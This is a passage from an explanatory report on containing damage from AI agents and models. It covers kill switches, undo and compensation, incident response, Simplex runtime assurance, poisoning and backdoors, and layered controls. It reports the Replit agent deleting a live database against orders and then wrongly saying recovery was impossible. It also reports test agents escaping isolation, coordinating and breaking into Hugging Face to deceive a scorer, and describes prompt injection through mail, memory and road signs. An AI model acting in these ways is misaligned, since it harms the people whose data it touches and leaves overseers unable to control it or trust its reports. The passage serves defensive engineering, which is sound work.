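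### Automatic halts and kill switches

An automatic halt stops an agent when a measurement crosses a threshold, and a kill switch lets a person stop it at any moment. Both have to work outside the model, because an agent may ignore an order to stop, as the agent in Yan's inbox incident did.

*Persistent Billable State* (2026) lists triggers for halting an agent when an attack may be running up the cost of using a model. The software halts the agent if its input suddenly grows, it makes too many tool calls or its total cost passes a limit. The strict setting allows 10 tool calls per session and the relaxed setting allows 30. The cost limit stops later calls but not the one that crosses it, so an owner must budget for one expensive call beyond the limit or reserve its cost beforehand.

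The accounts assistant could halt after three refused payments in an hour, or after its first attempt to look up more than 50 customers. A low threshold stops an attack sooner but interrupts the clerk more often. If month-end work triggers a halt every time, she will ask somebody to raise the threshold.

Much of the assistant's work continues after its process ends. If the assistant schedules five fraudulent payments on Monday for Friday, and the clerk stops the assistant on Wednesday, the bank will still make the payments unless somebody cancels them.

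| What can continue | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens | A copied token still opens the customer records | Cancel the tokens where they were issued |
| Scheduled jobs | Friday's payments, or a task that restarts the assistant each night | Hold the payments and disable the task |
| Subagents | An agent that drafts replies under its own token | Stop each one and withdraw its token |
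| Connections | A mail add-on that an attacker has altered | Disconnect it and replace the keys it could read |

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends the last of these measures when an outside component may be the source of an attack. It also says emergency measures should be reversible. In the finance office, suspending the assistant's account would therefore be better than deleting it, because deletion might destroy the logs that investigators need.

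### The harm of stopping halfway

Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. Suppose the assistant sends the bank a request to pay Brandt Paper €1,240, and a halt cuts the connection before the bank replies. The company does not know whether the payment went through. If it restarts the assistant and repeats the request, it may pay Brandt Paper twice.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts such a blind retry with reconciliation, in which the software treats the outcome as unknown until the outside service confirms it. The accounts assistant would ask the bank about the payment's reference number before trying again. If the bank also refuses to process the same reference twice, a repeated request does no harm.

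Some tasks cause problems if they are stopped partway. If an assistant cancels an incorrect payment and is halted before it schedules the replacement, the supplier receives nothing. Letting the task finish before halting the assistant would be dangerous if an attacker had chosen the remaining steps. It is probably safer to block all new actions immediately, list the unfinished tasks and let a person complete or reverse them.

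Letting an agent continue after a mistake also has risks. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer TechTarget interviewed, warns that the agent may base further actions on its first mistake and make matters worse. An agent that has just caused damage is therefore a poor choice for repairing it unsupervised.

### Undoable, compensable and permanent

An action is undoable if the company can restore the previous state exactly. It is compensable if another action can produce an acceptable result at a known cost, and permanent if neither is possible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces classes of this kind to database research of the 1980s and 1990s.

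*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the whole previous state, the person or agent doing the repair must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An audit log may meet only the first condition. The paper also adds a class for actions that are hard to recover from because the repair needs another person or an unpredictable amount of work.

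| What the assistant did | Class | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a draft reply | Undoable | Restore the saved version |
| Scheduled a wrong payment for Friday | Undoable until Friday | Cancel it |
| Paid Brandt Print instead of Brandt Paper | Compensable | Ask Brandt Print for a refund |
| Paid a fraudster | Hard to recover from | Ask the bank to recall the money, with no guarantee |
| Mailed out the customer list | Permanent | None |

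Three of these rows involve the same payment tool, so a tool's name alone does not determine its class. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 sets and labelled 115 of them irreversible, but these labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI model, his ratings matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools, and he rated most of the others as more severe. The ratings differed partly because people can reasonably disagree about whether an outsider might have observed a change.

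### Ways to make an action reversible

Engineers can often move an action into a milder class before the agent takes it. A dry run calculates the result without carrying out the action, so the clerk could see a list of Friday's payments and their total before anything reaches the bank. Delayed execution leaves time to cancel, as with the small payments the assistant schedules two days ahead. Both measures help only if someone reviews the planned action, so the most dangerous permanent actions still need approval in advance.

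A snapshot is a copy of the system's state at one moment. Versioned data keeps every earlier value, so one supplier's address can be restored without changing the rest. When an earlier state cannot be restored, a compensating transaction offsets the effect, for example with a refund. The saga pattern of 1987 gives each step in a chain a compensating action, and after a failure the software runs those actions in reverse order. According to *POLAR* (2026), the 2025 system SagaLLM has a model write compensating actions when it plans the work. POLAR itself looks for a recovery sequence before the action is taken, so that a person can inspect the sequence before approving the action.

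An early design for agents came from Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*. They argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the proposed code, and that an agent could therefore act first if its owner could undo the result. Their software, GoEx, offered two kinds of undo:

- In reversal, a language model writes a second command that should cancel the first, and the software can try the pair on a small test copy. Other users can keep working on the database, but the model may get the second command wrong.
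- In versioning, the database holds the change open until the user accepts or rejects it, or the version-control program Git stores earlier copies of the files. This gives a firmer guarantee but takes more time and storage.

For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending mail, GoEx restricted the agent's credentials. It looked for the name of a service in the user's request and supplied only that service's key. If the user had pasted a checklist that mentioned the bank into the request, GoEx would presumably have supplied the bank's key as well. Patil and colleagues presented a design and did not measure how often its undo worked.

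Waghmare and Sufi measured some recoveries on their own small test files and databases. Restoring a snapshot worked every time if nothing else had changed. But in all four tests where a colleague had edited another paragraph after the agent's change, restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit kept it. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

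Databases had the same problem. In one test, an agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. In Git, the documented way to undo a commit, or saved change, removed a colleague's later commit and left the agent's in place. These tests cover a few chosen cases and don't measure how often recovery fails in practice, but they show that an undo command can succeed and still lose data.

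Commercial products have similar limits. In August 2025, the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" function that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases and settings. Rubrik's general manager for AI told IT Brew (2026) that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

### The Replit agent that deleted a production database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin of SaaStr was building software with an AI agent on Replit, a platform for writing and running programs. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, although he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. No attacker was involved. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and the agent's permissions still allowed it to delete the data.

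The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had been wrong and "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data. Some reports repeat the agent's claim as fact, including California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, which says he could not reverse the changes.

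Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post of 20 July and called it unacceptable. He wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production (live) data, and that Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Fortune adds that the company improved its rollback system and created a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is the strongest of these repairs, because a development agent without access to the live database cannot delete it.

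The snapshots saved the data because they existed independently of the agent. Lemkin might have lost it anyway if he had believed the agent's report. After an incident, a company should therefore check its backups directly rather than ask the agent what is left. A rollback can also reverse more than the mistake. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback affects the entire development environment, including the user's own edits and the agent's conversation.

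### Finding what the assistant touched

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff who do not know generative AI well. It covers general preparation, then deals separately with attacks on AI systems, on their supply chains and on outside model providers. For each, it covers detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and work after the incident. "Containment" here means stopping harm already under way, unlike the limits in the accounts office, which exist before anything goes wrong.

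Suppose the clerk discovers on Wednesday that the assistant has paid €450 to the fraudster's account ending in 7731. Once somebody has stopped the assistant, the team has to find out what else happened. The Isle of Man's checklist covers which sessions were involved, what content the system retrieved, which records it opened, which tools it called, whether data left the company and whether anybody broadened the system's permissions. The team can trace every action that followed from the hostile mail, then search for earlier payments to the same account.

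OWASP notes that a serious incident can require reports under the EU's AI Act or its network security law, NIS2, each with its own deadline. In the same guide, OWASP advises developers to keep matching versions of code, settings, training data and models, so that a team can also restore an earlier model if the model itself is at fault.

### Memory that would restart the attack

Suppose the assistant has stored the note "Brandt Paper's account now ends in 7731" in its long-term memory. The company gets its money back, replaces the keys and restarts the assistant, but next month the assistant reads the note and asks to pay the fraudster again. *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) explains that text planted in an agent's memory continues to influence the agent in later sessions because the memory persists. The project checks each read and write, and compares stored entries with digital fingerprints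 to detect changes that bypassed those checks. The fingerprints will not reveal a false note that the assistant wrote itself in the normal way.

Deleting one note may not fully remove the false account number, which could also be in a conversation summary, a draft, the supplier register or another agent's memory. The original mail is probably still in the inbox, where the assistant can read it again. If each memory entry records which documents it came from, the team can delete everything derived from that mail. Otherwise the team has to restore a copy of the memory from before the mail arrived and lose whatever the assistant has correctly learned since.

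Restoring an agent's memory creates a different danger if the outside world has changed since that memory was saved. An assistant returned to Monday's state has no memory of paying Brandt Paper on Tuesday, and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes several 2026 studies of such repeated actions. Software can prevent them by keeping a separate record of what has already left the system. If a team instead restores the files but not the agent's memory, the agent may rely on facts that are no longer true, as *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns.

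There is still little research on this kind of repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in agents, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. None of them reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what resources it required.

### A customer list that has already left

Suppose the assistant emails 50 customer records to a stranger, and the clerk notices five minutes later. She can stop the assistant, delete the sent message and restore every database from the night before, but the stranger will still have the records. Waghmare and Sufi class intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message, because restoring a backup does not make the disclosed data secret again.

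The company can sometimes make the disclosed data less useful. A leaked password stops working once someone changes it, and the bank can replace a card number. But a customer's home address or payment history stays valid, and warning the customer only reduces any later harm.

Controls therefore have to act before the mail leaves. Once a session has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recorded agent runs, this rule would have triggered an approval request before all 29 harmful actions that they could attribute to an attack. A simpler rule that distinguished reading from writing would have done so before 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule would have added only nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. All 11 extra detections came from treating web requests as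 a possible way to leak data, and nobody tested whether a person would have refused the actions.

A running total can limit disclosure too. If the assistant may send out the records of at most 50 different customers a day, an attacker needs 200 days to obtain all 10,000. The company can ask a bank to return several days' payments at once, but it cannot take back records that the assistant has already sent. The cap therefore protects only the customers whose records the attacker has not obtained by the time somebody stops the assistant.

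## Limiting damage from models that classify, predict or advise

Many models only produce outputs. They label a road sign, score an invoice for fraud, predict whether a customer will pay or answer a clerk's question. Any harm comes from what a person or another program does with the output. The owner of such a model has no tools to withdraw from it, but can still limit the harm by restricting the step that follows the output, for example by capping the speed of a car or the size of a loan.

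### A car that misreads a stop sign

An attacker might put stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera software no longer recognises it. Researchers have published many such evasion attacks but have tested them mostly on academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested them on four car models from best-selling brands in the United States. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations, but they defeated certain functions of the commercial systems every time.

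One likely reason for the low success rate is that these systems remember a sign, once detected, until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore succeed at every moment when the camera might detect it, whereas a fake sign has to fool the camera only once. In a simplified calculation, an attack succeeds with probability q at each of n independent moments:

P(real sign stays hidden) = qⁿ

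P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An attack that has a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each of 20 moments hides it at all 20 in only 12% of cases. A fake sign that has a 10% chance of working at each moment works at least once in 88% of cases. The memory therefore protects the car against hidden signs but makes it more vulnerable to fake ones.

Vehicles that rely on models trained on both images and language are also open to prompt injection through signs. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs with misleading written instructions to steer such systems, including a real robotic vehicle.

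### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance limits what a faulty output can do while a machine is operating. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from 1994. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine. If a monitor detects danger, a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly takes over.

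Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a fast program sorts a list, but nobody can prove that it always works. The surrounding software lets it only rearrange the items, then checks that they are in order, which is much easier than sorting them. If the check fails or time runs out, a slower, proven program does the sorting, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

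Software often can't check in this way whether a steering command is correct. Simplex checks instead whether the machine would still be in a state from which the simple controller could recover. Let R be the set of such states, x the current state, u the complex controller's command and f(x, u) the state that should follow. The monitor lets the command through only if

f(x, u) ∈ R

Otherwise the simple controller takes over. Sha adds that faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, and that the simple controller must run on time and work despite the faults its designers allowed for. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller only has to maintain or restore safety, so it does not have to do everything the complex one does.

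Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its main flight-control software is new and sophisticated, while its second controller uses the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the second one can handle.

The complex controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites Auto GCAS, a system for fighter aircraft that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

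### Simplex with neural networks

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built a small rover that a neural network steers along a corridor (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). The network and the safety software run in separate virtual machines on one computer. The safety software measures distances with LiDAR, a laser sensor, and does not use the camera. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the software limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1 metre per second, and then stops it until a person allows it to continue.

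When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safety software triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also tampered with the network's output to double the rover's maximum speed. The safety software slowed the rover whenever it came too close to a wall, and the rover completed the course. The researchers concede that this tampering may not count as a proper cyberattack. The design made the rover harder to build, because every sensor and connection had to belong to one of the two virtual machines.

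Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, apply the idea to cars whose neural network overlooks an obstacle, a fault that recurred in the fatal crashes they reviewed. A conventional LiDAR algorithm looks for objects the car could hit, without identifying them. If it finds one in the car's path that the network has missed, the safety software brakes. The car avoids a collision for certain only below the speed

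v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the strongest safe braking, L the software's delay and D the distance available for stopping. In their simulation, a was 7.5 m/s², L was 0.01 seconds and D was about 21 metres, which gives a limit of 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h.

In a sample of road recordings made in clear weather, 7,565 obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 163 of them as missed by the detection algorithm. The researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected them all, and that most of the apparent misses came from inaccurate labels. In simulations below the speed limit, a car whose network overlooked a stationary vehicle did as well as one that braked from the start, but above the limit it crashed more often.

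This guarantee doesn't cover the altered stop sign, because the safety software doesn't read signs and the car still drives into the junction. The software would brake for a lorry standing there, but the proof covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so another car crossing at speed might still hit this one. A map of stop signs could supply the missing information if the attacker can't alter the map.

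Stopping can also cause harm. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened the traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of requests caused delays that added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that cars stopped in the middle of rides.

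Designers therefore also need a rule for returning control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. The paper's own design can hand control back to the neural network and retrain it after an unsafe command. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes software that checks the backup controller's commands during operation, so engineers do not have to verify that controller in advance.

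### A second check on a fraud classifier

A fraudster may have to reword his invoice many times before the screening classifier passes it, so the company could limit how often anyone can submit one. OWASP's *Input threats* calculates that an attack needing 10,000 attempts takes about a week at one attempt a minute. But an attacker can avoid this limit by practising on a similar model, so the company also needs a second check.

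The second check should use evidence that the fraudster cannot change by rewording the invoice. For example, a program could look up the account number in the supplier register. Another text classifier might make the same mistake as the first because it would read the same sentences. For malware, the second check could run a suspicious file in a sandbox and observe what it does. A safe default goes further and blocks every program that is not on an approved list, regardless of the classifier's result.

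The drawback is more false alarms. Suppose the company receives 10,000 invoices a year, of which 20 are fraudulent, at an average of €5,000 each. (All figures in the company's examples are illustrative.) The classifier wrongly holds 2% of genuine invoices. It misses 10% of frauds in ordinary times and 60% once fraudsters have adapted to it. The register check wrongly holds 3% of genuine invoices, mostly from new suppliers, and misses 20% of frauds. The company holds an invoice if either check objects. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of frauds missed, f₁ and f₂ the shares of genuine invoices held, and the checks err independently, then

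frauds missed by both = m₁ · m₂

genuine invoices held = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

| Per year | Classifier alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds missed in ordinary times | 2 | 0.4 |
| Frauds missed after fraudsters adapt | 12 | 2.4 |
| Genuine invoices held | 200 | 493 |

The register check prevents €8,000 of fraud in ordinary times and €48,000 after fraudsters adapt, but it raises 293 extra false alarms. It therefore pays for itself if a false alarm costs less than about €27 in ordinary times, or €164 after fraudsters adapt. Fifteen minutes of a clerk's time at €40 an hour costs €10, well below both thresholds. If each delay also led to a €50 late fee, a false alarm would cost €60, and the check would be worth running only after fraudsters adapt.

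The clerk may also develop approval fatigue, because even during an attack she would open about 28 genuine invoices for every fraudulent one. The company could reduce the number she opens by applying the register check only to large invoices. OWASP suggests switching to a more conservative mode when monitoring detects suspicious behaviour, but warns that an overly aggressive response can disrupt legitimate use.

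### A credit model trained on false records

Suppose the company uses another model to predict which customers will pay on time and sets their credit limits accordingly. In a poisoning attack, an insider adds false repayment records to the training data so that the model rates building firms as safe. Each credit decision looks ordinary, and the losses appear only months later when the firms fail to pay.

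Continuous validation means testing a model repeatedly on cases with known outcomes. OWASP recommends doing this after training, before release and, where the risk justifies it, periodically during use. It also advises storing test data separately, because an attacker who can change both the model and the test data can hide the damage.

The attack may still not show up in an overall accuracy figure. Suppose the company draws 2,000 fresh test cases each month and the model is normally right about 90% of them. Chance alone moves that figure by up to about 1.3 percentage points in most months. If the sample contains 40 building firms and the model is now right about 20 of them instead of 36, overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points. The company would probably overlook that drop, but a separate result for building firms would show a fall from 90% to 50%, which would be hard to miss.

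Once a test reveals a problem, the company can investigate, add human review, restrict the model to small decisions, switch it off or return to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version was trained before the insider began adding false records. If the insider began a year ago, last month's model is poisoned too, and a model from before the attack may no longer fit current customers.

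Rolling back a poisoned model does not change the decisions it has already influenced. If the company logged which model version produced each score, it can run the cases the poisoned version scored through the older model and compare the results. Suppose the poisoned version scored 600 applications and the older one would have led to a different decision on 60 of them. Staff can review those 60 first, though a disagreement does not prove the newer score was wrong.

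The company can lower a credit limit that a customer has not used, but it may never be paid for goods it has delivered. It can invite wrongly refused customers to reapply, if they have not gone elsewhere. It must also check the data for its next model, because it learns how reliably customers pay only when it gives them credit, and the poisoned model influenced which customers received it.

How much damage accumulates depends on how often the company tests the model. At ten decisions a day, monthly testing allows about 300 decisions before a test can detect the unwanted behaviour.

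### Why validation misses a backdoor

Continuous validation rarely finds a backdoor, because ordinary test sets do not contain its secret trigger. OWASP adds that attackers often design backdoors to pass such tests.

Suppose the credit model approves any application with a certain odd phrase in the comments field. Even if one ordinary application in 10,000 happened to contain the phrase, the chance that a test of 2,000 cases included none would be

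(1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

An attacker can choose a phrase that no honest customer would write. If it did turn up once, a single wrong answer would lower measured accuracy by 0.05 points, which nobody would notice.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated a backdoor in a model that recognised road signs. The model performed well on ordinary images but labelled a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a particular sticker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers can find. The proof does not establish how common such backdoors are.

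Rolling back to an earlier version helps little against a hidden backdoor, because nobody knows it is there, and if an outside supplier planted it, every version may contain it. A fixed limit on the model's decisions still reduces the damage. If ordinary software allows the model to grant at most €5,000 of credit without a separate check of the customer's accounts, an attacker who uses the backdoor's trigger gains at most €5,000 per application. An attacker with many false identities could still use it repeatedly, so the company also needs to limit the total credit the model can grant without that check.

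### Transparency, explanations and tests for bias

OWASP's list of controls against unwanted behaviour also includes transparency, explainability and testing for unwanted bias. These three controls reduce harm only if somebody acts on the information they provide.

| Control | How it could reduce harm | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about the system | Users know its accuracy and risks, and rely on it less where it is weak | Users do not read or remember the information |
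| Explanation of a single output | The reader notices a faulty reason and rejects the output | The explanation is convincing but wrong, or takes too long to check |
| Testing for unwanted bias | Testers notice that the model now treats one group differently | The attack does not affect the groups they compare |

Transparency could help the clerk if the assistant's screen warned her that a summary may repeat false claims from a stranger's mail. OWASP presents no measurements of how much such information changes behaviour, and the clerk would soon get used to a warning on every summary.

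Testing for bias can reveal an attack indirectly. If poisoned records led the credit model to refuse far more women than before, comparing refusal rates would expose the change. The usual tests compare legally protected groups, so they would miss the attack that favours building firms. A difference in refusal rates also doesn't prove an attack, since a model can learn a bias from genuine but unrepresentative data, though the company would have reason to correct the bias in either case.

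### Whether explanations reduce overreliance

OWASP suggests that an explanation can sometimes prevent overreliance by revealing how crude or mistaken a model's reasoning is. Experimental results are mixed. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people make decisions with the help of a model about as accurate as they were. The model's help improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the model's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

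Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found a more favourable result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five studies, 731 participants looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. However, anyone can check a maze solution by tracing the route, and many business decisions have no comparable test.

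If the credit model's explanation for a high score is that the customer paid its last 24 invoices on time, the clerk can check the ledger in a minute. But if the explanation is that the customer resembles other reliable firms, she can only decide whether to believe it.

Making people think before they accept a model's advice may work better than explaining the advice to them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of doing this with 199 participants, such as having them decide before they saw the model's answer. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. However, participants rated the most effective designs worst, so a company that introduced them might face complaints.

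### False advice that a person acts on

Suppose a forged email leads the assistant to tell the clerk that Brandt Paper has changed banks. She believes it, enters the new account in the supplier register and makes the payment herself. The assistant used its tools only to read her mail, so neither its permissions nor its sandbox could have stopped her. The €500 cap on new accounts would not help either if it applied only to the assistant.

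The company can still limit this harm by applying its controls to everyone. For example, the payment software can cap all payments to recently changed accounts until a second employee has telephoned the supplier on a known number. The cap limits the loss whatever caused the clerk's mistake.

Many decisions never pass through such software. The manager might ask whether Brandt Print is financially sound, and the assistant might wrongly answer that the firm is close to bankruptcy. If he ends a long partnership because of that answer, no program can block the decision.

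The company could forbid staff to use the assistant to judge a supplier's solvency. A ban works regardless of how persuasive the assistant's answer would have been, but only if people comply. The manager may put the same question to a chatbot on his phone, where the company has no control. A ban is therefore more likely to succeed if staff have another quick way to get an answer, such as a credit agency's report.

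Some experimental evidence supports showing sources. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, while explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect ones (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). But a source helps only if it supports the claim. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in answers from four AI search services, though current services may do better. Even a source that supports the claim can be false, as the forged mail from Brandt Paper would be.

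Lu, Wang and Yin found in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) that people who always saw a second opinion relied less on a model's wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones. This happened whether the opinion came from another person or another model. When people could choose when to ask another person, they sometimes relied less on wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones. The manager would gain little from asking a second model that reads the same false article about Brandt Print. Asking the firm's bank or its other customers would help more.

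He can also limit how much he risks on the answer. He could keep the partnership but place smaller orders for a month, pay only on delivery and ask Brandt Print for its latest accounts. This reduces his company's exposure if the advice was true. If it was false, the company has lost a month of normal trade and can resume its usual orders.

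## How the limits work together, fail together and are tested

Each control described so far stops some harms and misses others, so a company has to combine them. The company can list the worst things the accounts assistant could do with its four powers, decide how much of each the company could bear, and choose a control outside the model to enforce each limit. The list below assumes that the model behaves as badly as possible and that the clerk approves every request, since people in the approval experiments let many harmful requests through. All figures are illustrative.

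| Worst outcome | Bound | What enforces it | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes to a fraudster | €500 per payment to a new account, €1,000 a day to all new accounts | Payment software | €1,000 a day |
| Money goes to the wrong supplier, or to the right one too often | €2,000 per payment, five payments an hour, €10,000 a day in total | Payment software with a running total | €10,000 a day, some of it refundable |
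| Customer records leave the company | 50 different customers a day | Counter in the lookup tool | 50 customers a day, permanently exposed |
| The contents of the clerk's inbox leave | Ten messages a day to registered addresses, each of at most 5,000 characters and without attachments | Mail gateway | Private details in those messages |
| A program from an attachment attacks the office network | No network, no credentials and no files except the attachment | Virtual machine | A wrong total in a spreadsheet |
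| A fraudster's account number enters the supplier register | The assistant cannot write to the register | Database permissions | The clerk may enter the number herself |
| A false summary misleads the clerk | None on what she believes, but the payment caps apply to her too | Payment software | Bad decisions that involve no payment |

A limit on customer lookups does not cover the complaints and order histories that customers have sent to the clerk's inbox, so the mail gateway needs its own limit.

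The daily allowances renew only after the finance manager reviews the previous day's log. Between reviews, the assistant can therefore misdirect at most €10,000, including at most €1,000 to strangers, and expose the records of at most 50 customers. Approval screens, injection filters and model training make these losses less likely, but the table omits them because none of them sets a maximum. If the company cannot bear the exposure of 50 customers, it has to disconnect the assistant from the customer records.

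### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

Two controls in the table, the lookup counter and the mail gateway, protect the customer records. Suppose each is off on 10% of days because a software update has reset it. If the failures are unrelated, both are off on 0.1 · 0.1 = 1% of days, or fewer than four days a year. If one update sometimes resets both, they are off together more often.

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several controls at once. Reliability engineers estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that a control fails, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause it has in common with the other control. Then

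P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both controls fail separately. With Q = 10% and β = 0.2, the result is 0.02 + 0.0064 = 0.0264. Both controls are then off on about 2.6% of days, or nearly ten days a year.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two controls fail together | Three controls fail together |
|---|---|---|
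| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The last column assumes that the common cause disables all three controls. When a fifth of failures have a common cause, adding a third control reduces joint failures only from 2.6% to 2.1%. Keeping two controls and reducing the share of failures with a common cause to a twentieth lowers joint failures to 1.4%. The company would therefore gain more by separating its existing controls than by buying another.

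The 2.6% is better treated as a reason to doubt the 1% than as a forecast, because the model suits pumps and valves better than it suits fraud. Engineers can estimate β for machinery from records of past breakdowns, but a company with a new AI system has few such records. Unlike a mechanical fault, an attacker also looks for a weakness that several controls share and may wait for a day when they are all off.

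### What the assistant's controls might have in common

If a second copy of the same model reviews the assistant's payments, one persuasive invoice may mislead both copies. The SEAM study found that a model failed as both agent and reviewer more often than would be expected if the errors were unrelated.

Credentials and settings can cause the same problem. If the payment software, the lookup tool and the mail gateway all accept one administrator's login, anyone who obtains it can lift every limit. If they all read their limits from one settings file, a typing error can do the same. The company can give each program its own login and settings. It can also pay suppliers from a separate bank account that never holds more than €10,000. The balance then limits the loss even if every program in the office fails, as long as nothing tops up the account automatically.

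### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Three sets of incidents that came to light in 2026 provide evidence of how the limits fail. All three occurred in tests of models' hacking skills, for which the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary products have. The incidents are still useful evidence about the limits, which should hold however the model behaves, but they don't measure how often products misbehave.

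In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents in containers that should have isolated them from the internet and from each other. The agents could fetch software packages, but only through an internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many containers used the same credential for this server, so agents in separate tests could leave each other messages there. The agents also found previously unknown flaws in the server that gave them access to the internet. The block on direct connections stopped one agent from reaching the internet directly, but it then went through the server.

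Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Because they passed on what they found, one agent's success made the next agent's more likely, and a calculation that treats each agent as a separate attempt would leave out this effect.

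OpenAI missed several chances to intervene, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises. One of its teams noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights on the package server. After they made repairs, OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

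None of the boundaries around the agents ended the attack. Wijk and colleagues say activity dropped mainly because many agents' runs had ended and the break-in had produced little that helped the agents fool the scorer. Hugging Face had also replaced two of the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI contacted it.

OpenAI has since removed the package server from this environment and moved the agents' code into microVMs. It is adding two separate layers of network control, with protections to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says, in hindsight, that its new monitoring of models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but staff would still have had to act on it, as the June alert showed.

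### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

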